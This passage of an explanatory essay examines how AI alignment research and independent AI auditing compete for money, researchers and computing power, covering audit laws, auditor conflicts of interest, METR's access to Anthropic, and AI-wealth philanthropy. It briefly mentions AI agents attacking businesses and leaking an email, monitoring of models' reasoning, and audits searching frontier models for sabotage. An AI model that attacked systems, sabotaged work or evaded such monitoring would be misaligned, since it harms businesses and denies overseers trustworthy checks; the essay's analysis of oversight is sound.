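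Investors have also begun to fund evaluation. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Most of what it sells helps customers choose a model, which is a different task from finding out why an agent leaked an email. But it shows that a business can attract capital, and perhaps support itself, by testing AI.

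Audits cost little relative to the size of the companies being audited. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year, and Anthropic has listed on the stock market at a value of $1.5 trillion. If developers had to pay for audits, auditing could expand greatly without grant funding.

So far, few laws require AI companies to hire auditors. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), he also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept evaluators inside their companies. A registry lists auditors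 a company could hire, but it produces no income for them until a customer, an insurer or another law makes the company hire one.

The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would go further by writing testing requirements into federal law and giving independent verification organisations a central role. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using them. OpenAI supports the role the federal bill gives these organisations, and it endorsed California's two laws on the day Newsom signed them, which suggests it does not expect the cost to be a burden.

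European law instead makes companies create the records themselves, so no foundation has to pay for them. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, to record events automatically, and their makers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the postponement had taken effect.

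The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would break no law. The accord may bring auditors some work, but that work could disappear as soon as the companies' leaders lose interest.

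Foundations could reasonably leave routine logging to the market, but it would be much riskier to do the same with audits meant to uncover what a developer would prefer to hide.

### When the audited company pays

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member behind both laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". An evaluator can be useless without lying if it leaves out an awkward test or describes a serious finding in mild language to keep its contract.

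Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid a credit-rating agency to rate each bundle. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that when a bank did not get the top rating, it took the bundle to a more compliant agency. An agency that insisted on accurate ratings would have lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings were years away. The agencies held government certification throughout, so Scholl expects government licences to do little to improve AI audits if developers can choose among licensed auditors.

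In March 2024, *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recorded the concern that AI auditors may come to serve the interests of those who hire them. It favoured more federal support for independent auditing.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Federation of American Scientists, proposes the most detailed remedy. A federal body would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies, and decide which auditor examines which company. Suppose a developer pays $2 million into the scheme and its assigned auditor finds that it skipped a safety test. The developer cannot take its $2 million to a friendlier firm the next year, because the clearinghouse chooses the auditor.

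This would remove the incentive that corrupted credit ratings, but the fees would be voluntary. A company that feared a severe audit could stay out unless the law or its customers gave it a strong reason to join. If companies can leave, the clearinghouse itself might avoid offending them. The Federation also says that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. That is a concern for a new federal body, and it is partly why the Federation's plan leaves the technical work to private auditors.

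A less ambitious idea is a pooled fund. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that a separate organisation manage the money, partly to avoid antitrust trouble when competitors pool resources. The fund would define who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are acceptable. The article adds that money is not enough without professional rules and other checks.

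Anthropic agrees that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. For now, it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluators who work inside the company, and says the work is too urgent to wait. Under a different arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic may ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that evaluators are meant to hold no shares in the developer and take no funding from it.

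METR can afford this because donors support it, and it also took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the July attack. Those donors could have funded alignment research instead. The more independent of the developer an audit needs to be, the more it has to rely on charitable money, for which it competes with work such as debate theory. A law that made companies pay into a common fund for audits would ease that competition and protect the auditors.

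Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. A developer might then give auditors only the documents listed in a regulation. Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with METR allows much more, but Anthropic can end it.

### The people both fields want

Money is now easier to find than researchers. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Resolution's conditional $52 million depends partly on how well it hires. It offers salaries well above what non-profits and universities usually pay, but admits it cannot match the shares frontier developers give their staff.

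The two fields draw on some of the same scarce people, so one can gain a researcher at the other's expense. Barnes ran the experiments at OpenAI that exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate, and she later founded METR, which grew out of the evaluation team at an alignment organisation. If she had stayed with debate, alignment theory might be further ahead and outside evaluation further behind. Geoffrey Irving moved the other way, from a government institute that tests models to a non-profit devoted to alignment.

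In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the position paper on monitoring models' reasoning, along with a third employee. The company said the three had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI's critics will take that claim seriously, but outsiders can't easily check it. On either account, the conflict was between a company and staff who dealt with outsiders, and alignment research did not gain from it.

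The overlap covers only part of auditing. In their guidelines for policymakers, O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues say that a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and should also examine the company's incentives. A specialist in children's mental health who studies what a chatbot says to teenagers would not otherwise be working on complexity theory. The engineer who maintains a tamper-evident log probably could not have improved the theorem about debate, and few of the theorists Resolution wants would be good at interviewing managers about release procedures.

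The two therefore compete most for the few people who can run difficult experiments on frontier models and interpret the results. Resolution is recruiting research engineers and experimental researchers as well as theorists, and evaluators need people with the same skills. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six it is sending to Anthropic are more than a tenth of them. If Google and Meta each asked for the same arrangement, METR would have to commit 18 people in total, more than a third of its staff, leaving fewer to develop better methods.

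Companies face a similar choice with their own employees. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since the July attack, and staff have to respond to the alerts. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This work takes staff time, and alignment research loses nothing if that time comes from product engineers. But the people who best understand why a model misbehaved are often alignment researchers, and an investigation can occupy them for weeks.

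Training more people would relieve the shortage in both fields, though slowly. Training would help most if it covered skills that both auditors and alignment researchers use, such as designing experiments that a model cannot easily recognise as tests. A doctoral student with these skills could decide later which field needed them more.

### What happened to the promised computing power

Computing power is easier to reassign than people, because a company can use the same chips to train a product, run a monitor or test an alignment method. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out within four years how to align superintelligence.

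OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because the 20% referred to its 2023 computing power. If its total computing power had grown tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would have been only 2% of the new total. Even so, it would have been an unusually large commitment to research on systems that did not yet exist.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said that it never received anything close to the 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

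The computing power promised to OpenAI's alignment team did not go to auditors. Leike complained that safety had come second to "shiny products", and he listed monitoring and security alongside alignment among the subjects that deserved more of the company's effort. In the 2024 dispute at OpenAI, supporters of auditability and supporters of alignment research were on the same side, and both had reason to want a binding rule on how much the company spent on safety. An outside auditor with access to the allocation records could have established within a year whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, but the public instead found out from resignations and unnamed sources.

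This is one team at one company, so it cannot show that the two never compete for computing power, and they easily could within a fixed safety budget. Reading the transcripts of the July attack was expensive, and continuously running AI monitors on all of a company's agents would cost far more. If the head of safety had to pay for that out of the existing budget, experiments on debate would be an obvious place to cut. How much the company budgets for safety matters more to both fields than how the head of safety divides it.

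### Does talk of superintelligence crowd out present harms?

Money and staff partly follow attention, and some critics think long-term research takes more than its share. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people. They accept that AI carries long-term risks but argue that treating "imagined catastrophes" as calculable draws attention and resources away from harms that are already happening, such as algorithmic discrimination and poor conditions for the workers who help train AI.

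Their main target is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose one project would certainly save 900,000 people from a serious injustice today. Another has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction, and a trillion people might live in the future if humanity survives. The second project saves a million lives on average, so longtermism favors it. If we assume a thousand times as many future people, the second project saves over a thousand times as many people as the first, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

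Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities in such sums are expert opinions about events without precedent, unlike the odds of a coin toss. They also think the method hides a moral choice, because it leaves out the view that people have rights which no total of benefits can outweigh. They write that near-term accountability and long-term research could in theory inform each other, but not while one side uses a framework "designed to override the other".

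This is a serious criticism of one argument for long-term alignment research, but many supporters do not rely on that argument. If superintelligence arrives as soon as Irving expects, most of the people in danger are alive now, and preventing the disaster would protect their rights as well as their lives. A critic can still dispute Irving's date, but that is a factual disagreement and has little to do with future generations.

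As evidence that resources have moved, Müller and Spielkamp say that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, a figure they take from a 2023 forum post. They also note that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that people worried about catastrophe had money and access, but a crowding-out claim also needs evidence that accountability groups would have received either if those people had stayed silent.

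Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the claim directly in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about different risks.

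In Hoes and Gilardi's research, people who read about AI catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Participants in general worried much more about the immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi used large samples and registered their plans in advance, so the result is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of attention and more concern about one risk means less about the other.

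The experiment does not settle the stronger claim, that the two compete within institutions. A survey participant can worry about both, but a parliamentary committee has time for only a limited number of hearings, so a hearing on one can displace a hearing on the other. A reader's concern also has little direct influence on grants. A few people at Coefficient Giving approved $160 million in six weeks without needing a change in public opinion. And because participants read only a few headlines in one sitting, the experiment would miss any effect that years of news coverage might have on what people think of as "AI risk".

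Events in 2026 are a rough test of the stronger version, and they mostly count against it. Warnings about extreme risks became much louder after AI agents attacked businesses, and a former Anthropic employee wrote publicly that AI models might kill everyone. Lawmakers responded by taking more interest in auditors. Newsom signed California's two laws, nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluation, and CNBC wrote that evaluators had gone in two months from a "sleepy corner" of the industry to the centre of the debate. Fear of the most extreme outcomes seems to have brought auditability work more attention than it had ever had.

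AlgorithmWatch could fairly answer that these are the wrong audits. A team that spends four months looking for signs of sabotage in a frontier model may never check whether a company's software rejects too many job applicants with foreign names. If lawmakers come to think of an AI audit as a search for catastrophic risks, people who suffer ordinary discrimination might gain little from the new interest in auditing. Work on distant dangers could then crowd out work on present ones within auditing itself. California's record is somewhat reassuring, since legislators there put testing requirements in both a bill against discriminatory decisions and a bill against catastrophes. But a proper test of the claim would require counting hearings, grants and staff for each subject over several years to see whether the totals for one fell as those for the other rose.

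### Budgets that rise and fall with AI shares

The money available to both fields may soon grow substantially. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a public benefit fund that will hold 5% of its shares. Olson (2026) calculates in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the fund would have $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, which would give the fund $75 billion. Its seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The foundation that controls OpenAI owns 26% of the company. Olson values that stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion.

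AI safety might receive very little of this money. Anthropic says that much of its safety and interpretability research will continue inside the company, and it named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use for the fund. Charities that fight poverty or protect animals are also preparing for the money. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, points out that spending charitable money well is difficult. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan notes that this is a projection that assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

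Even a small share would transform both fields. One percent of $40 billion would give AI safety $400 million a year, two and a half times Resolution's whole grant. A funder with that much to spend could pay for every good proposal on debate or monitoring and would hardly need to rank them.

More funding could run into a shortage of people. Suppose 300 researchers have the skills to run difficult experiments on frontier models, and funders can already afford to employ 400. Another $10 million for alignment would produce very little additional research. It would raise salaries and draw some researchers away from auditing groups, whose donors would have to pay more to keep their staff. A large grant to one field could then harm the other even though neither is short of money. Grants that train people, or that pay for computing power and AI research assistants, would do less harm.

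The money is also unreliable because it depends on share prices. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, the benefit fund would fall from $75 billion to $37.5 billion, and the founders' promised gifts would also halve. A severe AI accident could cause such a fall, so the money might shrink just when auditors had the most to investigate. Coefficient Giving seems less exposed. In November 2025, Forbes India valued Tuna and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic at about $500 million, compared with roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's foundation.

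The couple moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle so that they would not profit from it personally. This removes a private conflict of interest, but a charity with shares in an AI company still has more to give away when the shares rise, and it may reduce its own budget if it pays for an audit that finds a dangerous fault. This conflict is greater for a fund that the developer owns, as Anthropic will own its benefit fund. Under the rule that evaluators should take no money from the company they examine, METR could not accept a grant from that fund, though an alignment group could. Resolution says it hopes to raise money from more sources later and mentions both the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic listing. It would have to consider whether such money made it harder to criticise the companies.

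A boom of this kind would therefore help alignment research more easily than independent auditing, but a crash would also hurt it more. An auditor who loses a donor can do a shorter examination this year and a longer one next year, and may still earn fees if the law requires audits. A research group six years into a difficult proof has no customers to replace a lost donor, and its members may not return once they have taken other jobs. Funders can reduce that risk by paying for long projects in advance while share prices are high. A law requiring developers to pay into a fund that the developers do not control would protect auditors better.
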